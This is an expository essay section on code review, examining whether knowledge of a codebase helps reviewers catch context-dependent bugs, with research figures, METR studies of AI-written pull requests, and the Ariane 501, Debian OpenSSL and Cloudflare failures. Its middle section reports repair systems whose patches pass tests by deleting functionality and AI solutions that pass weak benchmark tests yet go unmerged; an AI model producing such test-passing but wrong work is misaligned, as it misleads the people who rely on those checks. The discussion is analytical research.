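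The case is harder if the finance team keeps the refund job in its own repository and fetches the list over the network. A search of the shop's repository then finds only the packing list and the tests. This is worse than finding nothing, because it would reassure a newcomer who was careful enough to search. The shop's tests can't catch the mistake, since they never run the finance team's code. To find the refund job, the reviewer would have to know that the finance team uses the list, or search all of the company's code, if they have access to it.

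The fact may also exist only in someone's memory. Suppose the refund job is a script on a bookkeeper's own computer that reads the list from the shop's internal website, and the only programmer who remembers it is the colleague who set it up. Searching the repositories won't find it. The shop's server may log the script's visits, but a reviewer is unlikely to check the log without already suspecting something. The newcomer could ask the colleague, but has no reason to think there is anything to ask.

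The PR and the newcomer's reasoning are the same in all these versions, but an extra check would have achieved more in some than in others. A reviewer who already knows about the refund job can object in every version without searching.

### Asking for the missing information

In *Information Needs in Contemporary Code Review*, Pascarella, Spadini and colleagues (2018) collected 900 discussions that began with a reviewer's question, 300 each from the open-source projects OpenStack, Android and Qt. They sorted the questions into seven kinds of information need. Reviewers asked most often, by far, whether a different solution would work. Their next most common questions were about whether they had understood the change correctly, then the reason for the change, and then the context of the code.

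The interviewed reviewers regarded asking questions as normal. One said that the author's message should be enough to explain a change, and that he asked for more when it amounted to "fix these things". Others called in an expert on the relevant part of the system when they didn't know enough themselves. In most categories, half of the questions that got a reply got it within about seven hours. About 18% of the discussions had no reply, but that figure overstates the problem because authors often made the suggested change without replying.

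Reviewers can clearly fill some gaps by asking questions. But Pascarella and colleagues selected discussions that opened with a question, so their data can't show how often a reviewer lacked a fact and didn't ask. A question to the author also helps only if the author knows the answer or looks for it. If the newcomer asked why `open_orders` should leave out cancelled orders, the author would explain the packing list in good faith, and the newcomer would approve the change with more confidence. "Who else uses this function?" would be a better question, but the author might still answer it wrongly if the refund job is in another repository.

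*An exploratory study on confusion in code reviews* (Ebert, Castor and colleagues, 2021) covers reviewers who know that they don't understand something. The researchers analysed 54 survey responses from developers and 307 comments expressing confusion in Android reviews. About 41% of the respondents said they felt confused at least half the time when they reviewed code, compared with 12% when others reviewed theirs. The most common reason was a missing rationale for the change, with 66 of 507 mentions. Unfamiliarity with the existing code came third, with 47. When the researchers later asked 62 developers how often each reason occurred, long or complex changes came first. Missing rationale was still among the five most frequent reasons, and unfamiliarity with the code was in the group just below.

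The survey also covered what developers do about their confusion. Out of 116 mentions, developers cited asking for information in the review tool 36 times, studying the existing code or its documentation 28 times, and talking to colleagues outside the tool 12 times. Approving the change anyway and assuming the best came up only once. Blind approval also came up eight times among 98 mentions of the effects of confusion. One respondent called it clearly the worst outcome and said it is how serious bugs get into production.

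These figures count how often people mentioned something, not how often they do it, and few people like to admit that they approve code they don't understand. The first round of the survey also had a response rate of only 0.45%. Even so, the figures suggest that most reviewers who notice they don't understand something try to find out, which is evidence against the version of premise 4 in which reviewers approve the change without trying to understand it.

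The argument holds without that version, because the newcomer who approves the `open_orders` change isn't confused. Ebert and colleagues cite the software writer Phillip Armour, who distinguishes lacking a piece of knowledge from being unaware that one lacks it. A survey about confusion can only identify people who know they are missing something. Those who are unaware have nothing to report and no reason to study the code or ask anyone about it. In the personnel database, the confused programmer was the one who found out what IREC was for. A wrong change may therefore be safer if it confuses its reviewer than if it seems to make sense.

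### An illustrative count

A small calculation with invented rates shows how this could affect which defects get through review. Suppose that ten of 100 changes contain a defect, and that six of these defects are locally visible and four are context-dependent. A newcomer to the project and a veteran each review all 100 changes. They are equally careful, so both catch 80% of the locally visible defects. The newcomer catches 10% of the context-dependent ones, perhaps by asking a lucky question, and the veteran catches 60%.

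| Defects that pass, per 100 changes | Newcomer | Veteran |
|---|---|---|
| Locally visible (of 6) | 1.2 | 1.2 |
| Context-dependent (of 4) | 3.6 | 1.6 |
| Total | 4.8 | 2.8 |
| Context-dependent share of the total | 75% | 57% |

Context-dependent defects make up 40% of the defects before review, but 75% of those the newcomer lets through and 57% of those the veteran lets through. The share rises because both reviewers are better at catching locally visible defects. Even if the newcomer were attentive enough to catch every locally visible defect, 3.6 defects would still pass, which is more than the veteran lets through with ordinary attention.

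If the 80% rate is replaced with 50%, which is roughly the rate in the experiment by Fregnan and colleagues, the newcomer misses 6.6 defects and the veteran misses 4.6. Context-dependent defects are then 55% of what the newcomer misses and 35% of what the veteran misses, so inattention accounts for most of the veteran's misses.

The result also depends on how common context-dependent defects are. If they made up one in ten defects instead of four in ten, with the original detection rates, the newcomer would pass 2.7 defects per 100 changes and the veteran 2.2. Knowing the project would then prevent half a defect per 100 changes instead of two.

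## Which bugs look right and are wrong

Knowing a project helps a reviewer more when only an insider can recognise many of its bugs. Whether a bug takes an insider to recognise depends on whether the code breaks a rule that holds for all software or one specific to that project.

| What the code violates | Example from the shop | Can a newcomer recognise it? |
|---|---|---|
| A rule for all software | A function for the average price in a basket divides by the number of items, so it crashes on an empty basket | Yes, from general programming knowledge |
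| A written project rule | The 10% discount starts above level 2, although a comment says it starts at level 2 | Yes, if they find the rule and compare |
| An unwritten project rule | `open_orders` leaves out the cancelled orders that the refund job needs | Only by working it out from other code or asking someone who knows |

Crashes, corrupted memory and tasks that overwrite each other's data are mistakes in any program, so programmers have built many tools that look for them in anybody's code. But a tool can check a project's own rules only after someone has stated them in a test, a specification or at least a comment.

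A defect can break a rule that applies to all software and still be context-dependent, because applying the rule can require knowledge of the project. The average-price function crashes on an empty basket, but whether that is a bug depends on whether an empty basket can reach it. If the checkout blocks empty baskets, the author can fairly reply that the code needs no extra check. If somebody later lets customers save an empty basket, the same line becomes a bug even though nobody has changed it. A newcomer knows that a crash would be wrong but may not know whether it will occur.

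### How common bugs of meaning are

A *semantic bug* is code that is inconsistent with the requirements or the programmer's intention and doesn't fit a more specific category, such as a memory error. *Bug Characteristics in Open Source Software* (Tan, Liu and colleagues, 2014) examined 2,060 bugs from the Linux kernel, Mozilla and Apache by hand. Semantic bugs were the dominant kind, and they became more common as the software evolved, while memory bugs became rarer. This may be because tools for finding memory errors kept improving while each new feature added intentions that no general tool can check.

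*What we can learn from how programmers debug their code* (2021), a survey of developers, gives the same ranking for a different population, with 84% of the bugs described coming from commercial software. Memory bugs typically took four times as long to locate as semantic bugs, and so did concurrency bugs, which depend on the timing of parallel tasks. So semantic bugs are fairly easy to track down once somebody has noticed the wrong behaviour. A reviewer has to notice the problem before the program has misbehaved, which may be the harder part.

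*Which bugs are missed in code reviews* (2022) identified 187 bugs that reviewers had missed in 173 PRs from 28 open-source projects. Of these, 51% were semantic bugs, 15.5% were build bugs such as linking errors, about 2% were security bugs, and 1.6% (three bugs) were memory bugs.

Half of the missed bugs came from one project, the data-streaming system Kafka. Kafka is written mostly in Java and Scala, which manage memory automatically, so the low share of memory bugs is weak evidence of how well reviewers spot them. The study also can't show that semantic bugs are harder to catch than others, because the 51% figure, like the share of review comments that concern defects, is not a detection rate. If about half of all the bugs in the submitted changes were semantic, reviewers who missed every kind equally often would produce about the same figure.

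A semantic bug also doesn't have to break an unwritten rule. The discount bug is semantic with or without the comment that states the rule, and so is a slip by an author who knew the rule. The 51% is best read as a rough upper limit on the share of missed bugs that broke an unwritten rule. Perhaps half of the missed bugs broke a rule specific to the project, and fewer must have broken an unwritten one. Even this limit isn't strict, because a crash that depends on an unwritten fact about the system would appear in another category.

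### Plausible and correct patches

Research on automatic program repair distinguishes *plausible* patches from *correct* ones. One common type of repair system takes a buggy program and a set of tests, at least one of which fails, then tries many small edits and keeps any that make all the tests pass. A patch that passes all the tests is plausible, but it is correct only if it also does what the developers want in cases that no test covers.

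As before, W is what the project wants and C is what the code does. A patch is plausible if C(x) = W(x) for every input x in the tests, and correct if this holds for every x that can occur. The tests cover a handful of what may be billions of inputs, so a patch can easily be plausible without being correct.

In 2015, Qi, Long, Achour and Rinard re-examined the patches that three repair systems had produced. The great majority were incorrect and had the same effect as deleting some functionality. Suppose a shop's shipping calculator crashes when it is given an unknown country. A repair system can stop the crash by deleting the line that looks up the shipping cost, but then every customer gets free delivery. If the tests check only that the function finishes, they will all still pass.

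A person reading that patch would probably object to it, because a deleted price lookup looks odd even to someone who has never seen the shop's code. In code review, a *plausible-but-wrong change* passes the available checks and also reads well, but does something the project's developers don't want. The new filter in `open_orders` is an example. Language models are more likely than the older repair systems to produce such changes, because they learned from code that people wrote.

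Tests can also reject a correct change. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* reports an audit of SWE-Bench Pro, a set of programming tasks for AI systems that uses tests to grade the solutions. OpenAI estimated that about 30% of the tasks were broken. In some, the tests required details that the instructions omitted and that nobody could reasonably have inferred. In others, the tests covered too little of the requested feature, so incomplete solutions could pass. Experienced engineers found this coverage problem in 9.4% of the benchmark's tasks, and an automated review flagged it in 4.1%.

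The second problem is also one of implicit context, but in the tests instead of the review. The original contributors had often settled such details in long discussions with the project's maintainers. Someone who receives only the task description doesn't know what they decided and fails for a reason unrelated to programming skill. OpenAI gave its investigating AI agents access to the repository to separate these cases from ordinary ambiguity, since nearby code and conventions often clarify a vague instruction.

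### What maintainers reject after the tests pass

If tests miss some of a project's requirements, maintainers will probably reject some of the changes that pass them. In March 2026 METR, a research organisation that measures what AI systems can do, published a study that tested this. It used SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of 500 real problems from open-source projects, in which a solution succeeds if it passes automatic tests.

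METR recruited four active maintainers from three of those projects: two from the machine-learning library scikit-learn, one from the documentation tool Sphinx and one from the testing tool pytest. The maintainers reviewed 296 AI-written PRs for 95 of the benchmark's problems and decided whether they would merge each one. Five models from mid-2024 to late 2025 wrote these PRs, and the main analysis covered only those that passed the automatic tests. METR didn't tell the maintainers whether a person or a model had written each PR.

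The maintainers also reviewed 47 of the original human solutions, which the projects had merged years before, and accepted only 68%. METR therefore treated 68% as the best score anyone could expect from these reviewers and divided each model's merge rate by it. Suppose, for illustration, that a model passes the tests on 60% of the problems and that maintainers would merge its solution on 34%. The adjusted merge rate is 34/68, or 50%, so the gap between the pass rate and the merge rate shrinks from 26 points to 10.

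After this adjustment, the models scored on average 24 percentage points higher when judged by the tests than when judged by the maintainers. Without it, the gap was 35 points. METR concluded that maintainers would not merge roughly half of the AI-written PRs that passed the tests, even allowing for inconsistency in the maintainers' decisions. The adjusted gap was 18 points in scikit-learn, 23 in Sphinx and 43 in pytest. Sphinx and pytest had only one reviewer each, so these differences may be due to the reviewer as much as the project.

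It would be a mistake to read this as half of the passing changes behaving wrongly. Maintainers had to give a main reason for each rejection, and METR offered three:

- **Core functionality:** the PR doesn't resolve the problem, or the solution has bugs.
- **Breaks other code:** the PR causes failures elsewhere in the project.
- **Code quality:** the code is long-winded, ignores the project's standards or has similar faults.

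Only the first two reasons concern behaviour. A change that the maintainer rejects for code quality may do exactly what the project needs but be written in a way that nobody wants to maintain. The mix of reasons varied between models. Claude 3.7 Sonnet passed the tests far more often than its predecessor, but maintainers also found faulty core functionality in more of its passing solutions. Claude 4 Opus barely raised the merge rate, but many solutions that would previously have failed the tests now fell short only on quality. Claude 4.5 Sonnet improved mainly on quality, where GPT-5 was substantially weaker than Anthropic's models.

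The rejections for behaviour support part of the review argument. Some changes in real projects pass their tests but behave wrongly, and people who know those projects catch some of them. But METR didn't ask any newcomers to review the same PRs. A competent outsider might have spotted the same faults by reading carefully, in which case the maintainers' experience made no difference.

Maintainers accepted only 68% of the human solutions, even though their own projects had once merged them, so a merge decision is an imprecise measure of correctness. The maintainers rated the average human solution as 90% of the way to being acceptable, so many of the rejections were probably over small points. Standards may also have changed since the original merges.

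METR lists further reasons for caution. The models got one attempt, whereas human contributors normally get comments and try again, so the result doesn't show that the models could never satisfy a maintainer. Better instructions might have fixed many of the quality problems, and newer models may do better. The reviews were somewhat artificial, since the problems were old and the maintainers couldn't run the projects' usual automatic checks. The maintainers may also have recognised some of the human solutions, which would have raised the 68% and made the adjusted gap too large. However, METR asked the maintainers to overlook missing tests, which favoured the models.

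### Failures that needed no private knowledge

METR's earlier *Research Update*, published in August 2025, makes it harder to blame missing context for every rejection. An agent based on Claude 3.7 Sonnet attempted 18 tasks from two large open-source projects. Fifteen came from stdlib, a JavaScript library, and three from Hypothesis, a Python testing tool. The agent's code passed the human-written tests in 38% of its attempts. METR's staff reviewed 15 of the PRs by hand and found that none were ready to merge.

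METR considered whether the agent failed because it lacked information. Its staff read all the task descriptions and judged that none required private knowledge, because both projects hold their discussions in public and document their code well. If they were right, unwritten facts can't explain the failures.

The faults fit that judgement. Four of the 15 reviewed PRs had passed the tests, but all four had inadequate tests of their own. Three had missing or incorrect documentation, three had formatting or similar problems, and two had other quality problems. Only one had a fault in its core functionality. A project can write down what it expects of tests, documentation and formatting, and these projects mostly had. METR estimated that a person would need an average of 26 minutes to make each of the four acceptable. The original developers had taken about 1.3 hours per task over the whole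 set.

Four PRs are a very small sample, and both projects have stricter standards than most. A company's internal code is also more likely to depend on facts that outsiders can't look up. The study shows only that a model can fail a project's standards even when it has access to all the relevant information.

One of the faulty changes looks good enough that most readers would accept it. Hypothesis generates test data for a given type, such as whole numbers, and a user asked for support for type aliases, which are new names for existing types. The agent added a short piece of code that looks up the type behind the alias and generates data for that type. But Hypothesis also lets users register their own data generator for a type, and the agent's code ignored any generator registered for the alias itself. The human-written tests caught the mistake. A reviewer without those tests could also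 have caught it, because a comment on the request recommended treating aliases much like a similar feature in the neighbouring code.

Another task suggests that METR's judgement about private knowledge may have been a little too confident. The agent had to write a function that runs a given piece of code once for each element of a list. Its version returned the list and skipped empty positions, and the human version did neither. The instructions didn't specify which was right, and no test covered either difference. METR's reviewer found it unclear what the function should return or how it should treat empty positions, and accepted the core functionality as correct.

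The project's maintainers may have had a convention that the reviewer didn't know, or they may never have considered the question. An outsider can't tell which. The documents may lack a rule because nobody has decided on one, in which case even the most experienced reviewer has nothing to recall and someone has to make the decision.

### Three failures on record

Investigations of large failures often show which fact was missing or who had it, while counts of bugs and rejections rarely do. The three investigations below are not a representative sample, since a fact that only a former employee remembered might never have reached a report, but they allow a closer look at whether a reviewer could have found the mistake.

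#### Ariane 501, 1996

On 4 June 1996, the first Ariane 5 rocket veered off its path and broke up about 40 seconds after its flight sequence began. The official inquiry report, *Ariane 5 Flight 501 Failure* (Lions, Lübeck and colleagues, 1996), traced the loss to guidance software that engineers had reused almost unchanged from Ariane 4. The software converted a value related to horizontal velocity into a 16-bit whole number, which can't exceed 32,767. Ariane 5 built up horizontal velocity five times faster than Ariane 4, so the value exceeded that limit and both guidance computers shut down.

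The engineers had found seven variables that might cause such an error and protected four. They left this one unprotected because they believed that it was physically limited or had a large safety margin, which was true for Ariane 4. The inquiry found no reference to this justification in the source code and concluded that the volume of documents had "essentially obscured" the assumption from external reviewers, though not deliberately. The project's partners had also agreed to leave the new rocket's trajectory out of the guidance system's specification. As a result, reviewers lacked the connection between the software's limit and the rocket's speed, two facts that others on the project knew.

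Reading a diff would have helped little, because the faulty line was old code reused in a new rocket. A wider review could have found the problem. The inquiry called the review process a contributory factor, though it acknowledged that such errors are hard to detect. It recommended that reviewers identify the code's implicit assumptions, give the justifications as much attention as the code, and include people from outside the project. An outsider can compare an assumed limit with a planned trajectory if both are written down.

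#### Debian's change to OpenSSL, disclosed in 2008

In May 2008 the Linux distribution Debian announced a serious flaw in its version of OpenSSL, a widely used encryption library. *New openssl packages fix predictable random number generator* (Weimer, 2008) dates the first faulty version to September 2006. The faulty version could produce only 32,767 different keys of a given type and size for SSH, a system for remote login, so an attacker could try them all.

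A Debian developer wanted to silence warnings from Valgrind, a tool that reports when a program uses memory before putting anything in it. The warnings led to two identical lines of code. *Debian vulnerability has widespread effects* (Edge, 2008) explains that one could be removed with little harm, but the other added fresh randomness to OpenSSL's random number generator. The developer told an OpenSSL mailing list that he had no idea what effect removing the lines would have, and asked for opinions. Someone with an OpenSSL email address favoured removing them "if it helps with debugging". *Debian, OpenSSL, and a lack of cooperation* (Edge, 2008) adds that those who replied probably didn't realise he meant to change the version that Debian shipped.

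The missing fact was in the functions around the two lines, but OpenSSL's developers hadn't documented there that they used uninitialized memory on purpose. Laurie (2008) insists in *The perils of security tools* that his OpenSSL team would have rejected the change if Debian had submitted it. Cox (2008), in *Lessons from the Debian/OpenSSL Fiasco*, also thinks that an OpenSSL developer who saw the file before and after would probably have caught the mistake. Hudson (2008) gives a reason for doubt in *The actual change*. He had handled vulnerability reports for other security software, but he missed the difference when he first read the diff, after the flaw was public.

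Lack of project knowledge explains the developer's mistake better than it explains the OpenSSL developers' reply. Cox suspects that they answered without looking at the code, in which case they had the knowledge but didn't apply it. The case also shows that asking the right people can fail. The developer knew that he didn't understand the code and consulted them, but his message didn't name the functions that contained the lines. Tests were little help either, because each run still produced numbers that looked random, and Cox could not think of a plausible test that would have exposed the flaw.

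#### Cloudflare's outage, 18 November 2025

Cloudflare delivers and protects web traffic for other organisations. At 11:05 UTC, its engineers began to roll out a change to database permissions so that users could see details of tables they could already access. Cloudflare (2025) reports that this affected an unrelated program for detecting bots. Every few minutes, that program queried a table's column names without specifying a database, because somebody had assumed that the results would cover only one database. After the change, they covered two. The resulting file exceeded a limit of 200 entries, and the software that routed customers' traffic crashed. Most traffic was flowing again by 14:30.

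The people who changed the permissions evidently didn't know that the bot program relied on the old answer. The query was in Cloudflare's code, but the only sign of its assumption was a missing condition. A reviewer of the permissions change would have seen a sensible security improvement, much like the tidy new filter in `open_orders`. To object, they would have had to know about the query already, or find every program that read this kind of information and notice that one of them lacked the condition.

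A reviewer could have prevented the outage more easily earlier, when someone wrote the code that read the file. That code used Rust's `unwrap`, which stops the program if an operation has failed. In May 2026, after several months of repairs, Cloudflare wrote that a rule against using `unwrap` outside tests and build scripts would have led reviewers to reject the change. A newcomer could apply this rule without knowing anything about databases or bots.

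The claim is made with hindsight, and forbidding one command would not have been enough. The author would also have needed a sensible way to continue with a bad file. Cloudflare's *Code Orange* (2025) suggests falling back on checked default values, which would have let traffic through but made bot detection less precise. A reviewer who asked what would happen if the file was wrong could have requested that fallback without predicting the permissions change.

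## What experience with a codebase adds to a review

A newcomer can apply a rule such as "no `unwrap` outside tests" on their first day, but much of what a long-serving reviewer knows is harder to hand over. In *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks*, Kwa, West and colleagues (2025) call this kind of knowledge *context*: information that experienced employees use to complete a task, but that is missing from the task description and unknown to most outside experts. In their example, a maintainer fixing a bug guesses at the cause from earlier bugs in the same package, finds the faulty code quickly, and knows the organisation's priorities well enough to choose between a quick patch and a thorough repair.

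The same knowledge lets a reviewer object to a change that looks fine. At the online shop, a veteran may remember that refunds stopped for a weekend after someone filtered `open_orders` the same way. The veteran also knows about the bookkeeper's script, and that a one-line change to this function needs closer review than a hundred-line change to the page footer.

A reviewer who knows the codebase well may even notice what a change is missing. Suppose a PR adds a sixth membership level to the discount function, but the invoice module keeps its own list of levels and the author hasn't updated it. The invoice file won't appear in the diff, so a reviewer will notice the omission only if they expect to see that file there.

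To find out how much this knowledge helps, researchers have to separate it from general skill. That is difficult because people who have spent ten years on a project have also spent ten years programming.

### How quickly reviewers become useful

Bosu, Greiler and Bird, in *Characteristics of Useful Code Reviews* (2015), measured reviewers' experience with individual files at Microsoft. They first asked seven developers to rate 145 comments on their own changes. Guided by the ratings, they labelled another 844 comments by hand and trained a program to tell useful comments from useless ones. The program relied mainly on whether the author later changed the code within one line of the comment. In tests, about 89% of the comments it classified as useful were useful, and it found 85% of the useful ones. They then applied it to 1.5 million comments from 190,050 reviews in five projects.

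| Reviewer's experience | Useful comments without it | Useful comments with it |
|---|---|---|
| Has reviewed the file before | 32–37% | 65–71% |
| Has changed the file before | 60–67% | 63–74% |
| Has spent a year at Microsoft (four projects) | 60–62% | 66–70% |

The ranges cover the different projects. The fifth project, Exchange, showed no steady trend with time at the company.

Having previously reviewed the file made by far the largest difference. Having changed it added 1 to 11 percentage points, and people who had changed it ten times did no better than those who had changed it once. Bosu and his colleagues think this is because many teams let new developers review code before they may change it, so most people who change a file have already learned about it as reviewers. A year at the company added only 5 to 10 points, which suggests that knowing the particular file matters more than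 seniority.

In the interviews, code authors especially valued comments about situations in which their code might fail, and said an experienced reviewer could help when they didn't know a particular environment or scenario. According to Bosu and colleagues, first-time reviewers may report false problems because they have made wrong assumptions about the design.

However, part of the gap comes from the definition of "useful". Authors didn't count questions that a reviewer asked only to understand the code, since the answers did not improve it. Newcomers probably ask more of these questions, so they score lower even if asking is the right thing to do. "Who else uses this function?" would count as useless if the author answered it and changed nothing. Remarks about spelling and indentation did count as useful. Neither the share of comments that concern defects nor the share that are useful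 measures how many bugs the reviewer missed.

Reviewers also caught up quickly. Their share of useful comments rose until they had reviewed a file about five times, then levelled off at 70% to 80%. The Microsoft talk summary that Entropic Thoughts quotes describes faster learning. There, the share rose from 33% for reviewers with no earlier contact with the code to about 67% at the third review, and reached the project's long-term average at the fourth. Greiler co-wrote both papers, so their data may overlap.

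Four reviews are too few to learn about years of a project's failures. The reviewers more likely learned how the file was organised, what it was for and which conventions it followed, and a newcomer can find much of that in the code. This is encouraging for teams with new reviewers, but long experience may still help. If a veteran's memory prevented one serious bug in every 500 comments, the share of useful comments would rise by only 0.2 percentage points, which this study could not have detected.

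A later study by Turzo and Bosu found no significant link between the usefulness of a review and the reviewer's experience writing or reviewing the files involved. Reviewers with more general coding experience did tend to give more useful reviews. Bosu worked on both studies, so the doubling he found at Microsoft may depend on the company or on how researchers measure usefulness.

### Whether experienced reviewers miss fewer bugs

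*Investigating Code Review Quality* (Kononenko, Baysal and colleagues, 2015) studied how often reviewers missed bugs in changes that entered the main repository of Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser, during 2013. For each later bug fix, an algorithm traced the lines that the fix removed to the earlier change that had last touched them. The researchers assumed that this change had introduced the bug and that its reviewer had missed it. By this method, 54% of 28,127 reviews missed at least one bug.

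The true figure is probably lower. Mozilla's tracker doesn't distinguish bug reports from requests for new features, so the researchers had to treat every change as a fix. If a programmer replaced an old line to add a feature, the old line's reviewer could be counted as having missed a bug.

The researchers then used a regression to estimate how the chance of missing a bug varied with the reviewer's experience, holding patch size and other technical factors constant. Reviewers who had completed more reviews missed fewer bugs, in Mozilla as a whole and in each of its three largest modules. For Mozilla as a whole, the coefficient was −0.013 for each unit of the logarithm of past reviews. Assuming natural logarithms, a reviewer with ten times as many past reviews was about three percentage points less likely to miss a bug (0.013 × ln 10 ≈ 0.03). The same calculation gives nine points for Firefox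 for Android. Patch size mattered more. Across Mozilla, a patch ten times as long raised the chance of a missed bug by about 23 points.

A reviewer's total number of past reviews reflects both general skill and knowledge of Mozilla's code. Kononenko and colleagues also counted each reviewer's past reviews in the particular module, which would have helped to separate the two. But this count overlapped so much with their other measures that they had to drop it from two of the four models, and a variable selection procedure removed it from a third. In the fourth model, which covered Firefox for Android, more experience with the module was associated with slightly more missed bugs. That may result from the overlap, since every review in a module also adds to the reviewer's total.

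The study also can't show how well a real newcomer would review a patch. Mozilla normally sends patches to the module's owner or one of the owner's close colleagues, so even the less experienced reviewers usually knew the code.

Experienced reviewers may also get the harder patches, because Mozilla's reviewers can pass a patch on to someone better able to judge it. This can hide the benefit of experience. Suppose a veteran misses bugs in 30% of hard patches and 10% of easy ones, while a newcomer misses them in 50% and 15%. If 80 of the veteran's 100 patches are hard and 80 of the newcomer's 100 are easy, the veteran misses bugs in 26 patches and the newcomer in 22, even though the veteran is better at both kinds. Kononenko and colleagues controlled for patch size and the number of files, but a short patch can be hard too, as the filter in `open_orders` shows.

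Researchers have separated the two kinds of experience more successfully for authors than for reviewers. Aranda (2011), in *Ownership, Experience, and Defects*, summarises a study in which Foyzur Rahman and Premkumar Devanbu used version histories to identify who had written code that later needed repair. Authors with more experience of a file were less likely to introduce defects in it, but their general experience in the project showed no such correlation.

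Authors and reviewers need many of the same facts. Knowing about the refund job would stop a developer from writing the new filter and a reviewer from approving it. But a reviewer has only a few minutes to remember the fact and see that it applies, so the knowledge may help reviewers less than it helps authors. At Mozilla, the author's experience made little difference to whether the reviewer missed a bug, which surprised Kononenko and colleagues.

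Most of the evidence still links experience with the particular code to better reviews. A briefing on 18 studies, *modern code review performance and human factors*, reports that expertise in a subsystem was a good indicator of review quality in more than 100,000 reviews from open-source projects, including Apache and the Linux kernel. Researchers have found the same relationship at Microsoft and Mozilla and in the open-source projects Qt and OpenStack. In the Chromium browser, files that experienced reviewers had checked contained fewer security vulnerabilities.

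These are correlations. A more convincing test would be an experiment that gave maintainers and equally skilled outsiders the same changes, some with planted context-dependent defects, and compared how many defects each group found. Neither the experiment by Fregnan and colleagues nor METR's study of AI-written PRs made that comparison, so the detection rates for the newcomer and the veteran in the earlier illustration are still guesses.

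### When the people who know the code leave

When developers leave a project, they take much of their unwritten knowledge with them. If that knowledge prevents bugs, bugs should become more common after they leave.

In 2010, Audris Mockus studied a large software project and found that customers were more likely to report defects in code from parts of the organisation that people had recently left (summarised in Aranda, *Organizational Volatility and Its Effects on Software*, 2011). An influx of newcomers didn't seem to increase defects, perhaps because they started with simple tasks. Technical complexity was the main cause of defects, but measures of organisational change explained more than 20% of the variation in how fault-prone the code was.

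Lost knowledge is only one possible explanation. *Organizational Volatility and Post-release Defects* (Donadelli, Zhu and Rigby, 2015) reports that the project belonged to the telecommunications company Avaya, which was laying people off and experimenting with outsourcing at the time. Low morale or rushed handovers could have harmed the software even if everyone who left had written down all they knew. When Donadelli and colleagues applied Mockus's model to the Chrome browser, both departures and arrivals were associated with fewer defects, while lower expertise among the developers was associated with more.

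*Impact of Developer Turnover on Quality in Open-Source Software* reports that the activity of newcomers from outside the project lowered quality in the five projects it covers. Turnover evidently has different effects in a company that is cutting jobs, a growing browser project and a volunteer community, so counting departures is a poor substitute for measuring what the remaining people know.

After a module's main author leaves, some of the people who reviewed its changes may still remember why the code works as it does. *Code Ownership Revisited* (2016), on the research-summary site It Will Never Work in Theory, describes a study of six releases of Qt and OpenStack. In a typical module, 67% to 86% of the developers involved had written none of the changes and had only reviewed them.

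### How much time context saves

Kwa and colleagues at METR directly compared people with and without context, but only on speed. They had outside contractors resolve five real issues from one of METR's internal repositories. The contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as the repository's maintainers.

Lack of general skill probably doesn't explain this, since METR describes its contractors as likely to be much more skilled than the average software engineer. But five issues from one organisation are too few for a precise estimate, and the maintainers may have been unusually fast for other reasons too.

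The experiment suggests why a newcomer might find fewer defects in a review, though it didn't measure how many either group would find. The reviews that Gullstrand Heander and colleagues observed took 19 minutes on average. If a newcomer needed five times as long to reach the same understanding, the review would take 95 minutes, and at 18 times it would take nearly six hours. Few teams would allow that much time for an ordinary change, so the newcomer would have to decide with less understanding. The comparison is rough, because reading a change may depend less on context than fixing a bug does.

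METR also gave the five issues to GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and o1, three AI models from 2024. The models' results were consistent with their performance on METR's other tasks when METR measured each issue's difficulty by how long the contractors took. Kwa and colleagues suggest that the models were therefore more comparable to a person with little context than to a maintainer. This supports premise 5, but only for models that are now two years old.

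### What happens when experts work with AI

Another METR experiment combined the two kinds of knowledge by giving AI tools to people who knew their code very well. *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025) studied 16 developers who had worked on their repositories for an average of five years. The repositories averaged 1.1 million lines of code. The developers listed 246 tasks they wanted to do anyway, and the researchers randomly decided whether AI was allowed for each one.

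The tasks took 19% longer when the developers were allowed to use AI, with a 95% confidence interval of 2% to 39% longer. The developers had expected AI to shorten the tasks by 24%, and afterwards they believed it had shortened them by 20%.

Becker and colleagues examined 21 possible explanations for the delay and found evidence that five contributed. One was implicit repository context, meaning that the developers relied on knowledge of their projects that the AI tools didn't have. Without that knowledge, a tool can produce code that its user has to correct, when the user might have written it correctly the first time. But the experiment varied only whether developers could use AI, not how much project context the tools had, so it can't show how much of the delay came from missing context.

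The slowdown may no longer exist. In August 2025, METR (2026) began a larger experiment with newer tools, 57 developers and more than 800 tasks. With AI, tasks took an estimated 18% less time for the ten developers who had taken part in the first trial (interval from 38% less to 9% more) and 4% less time for the 47 new participants (from 15% less to 9% more). Both intervals included zero.

METR considers these figures unreliable and probably too low. Between 30% and 50% of the developers said they had held back some tasks because they didn't want to do them without AI. Others refused to take part, and the lower pay, $50 an hour instead of $150, may have put some people off. Developers who ran several AI agents at once also found it hard to say how long a task had taken. METR thinks AI was probably speeding developers up by early 2026, but it can't tell from its data by how much.

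Comparing the two groups is a weak test of the missing-context explanation. The new participants came from a wider range of projects, including smaller and less mature ones, which should have less history for a tool to miss. If missing context had been the main obstacle, one might expect them to gain more from AI than the original group. Their estimated gain was smaller, but the intervals overlap so much that the difference may be due to chance.

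METR has since tried giving everyone the same task, so that participants couldn't choose what to submit. In METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026), published in November, participants had eight hours to make a model-training script run faster, using one of two randomly assigned Anthropic models. Those with the newer model, Fable 5, needed about 4.4 hours to reach the result that those with Opus 4.6 reached in eight, which makes them 1.8 times as fast. No group worked without AI, and the task didn't come from a project that the participants had maintained for years. The pilot therefore shows that models are improving quickly, but not whether the newer one copes better with a project's unwritten rules.

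### Where veterans have no advantage

Familiarity can also make a reviewer less likely to question something. A newcomer reading `open_orders` might ask why a cancelled order counts as open, which a veteran stopped wondering about years ago. The question could lead someone to write down the reason, or to discover that the reason no longer applies because the refund job moved elsewhere last month. Confusion about the code had the same benefit in Letovsky and Soloway's personnel database.

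Turzo and Bosu found that reviews were less useful when the author and reviewer had often reviewed each other's work, and they recommend discouraging such pairings. In the Microsoft study, comments from reviewers on other teams were slightly more useful than those from the author's own team in all five projects. The difference was below 1.5 points in four of them, which is too small to justify preferring outsiders, but reviewers clearly didn't need to be on the author's team to make useful comments. Many of these outsiders may have known the file well.

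Leaving code to the one person who knows it best has risks too. Rahman and Devanbu found that code needing repair was more often the work of a single developer than of several. This seems to conflict with *Code Ownership and Software Quality*, which linked clear ownership to higher quality in four major Microsoft products, but the measures differ. A file can have a clear owner and still contain contributions from several people, which may give a project both someone responsible for the code and someone who asks questions about it.

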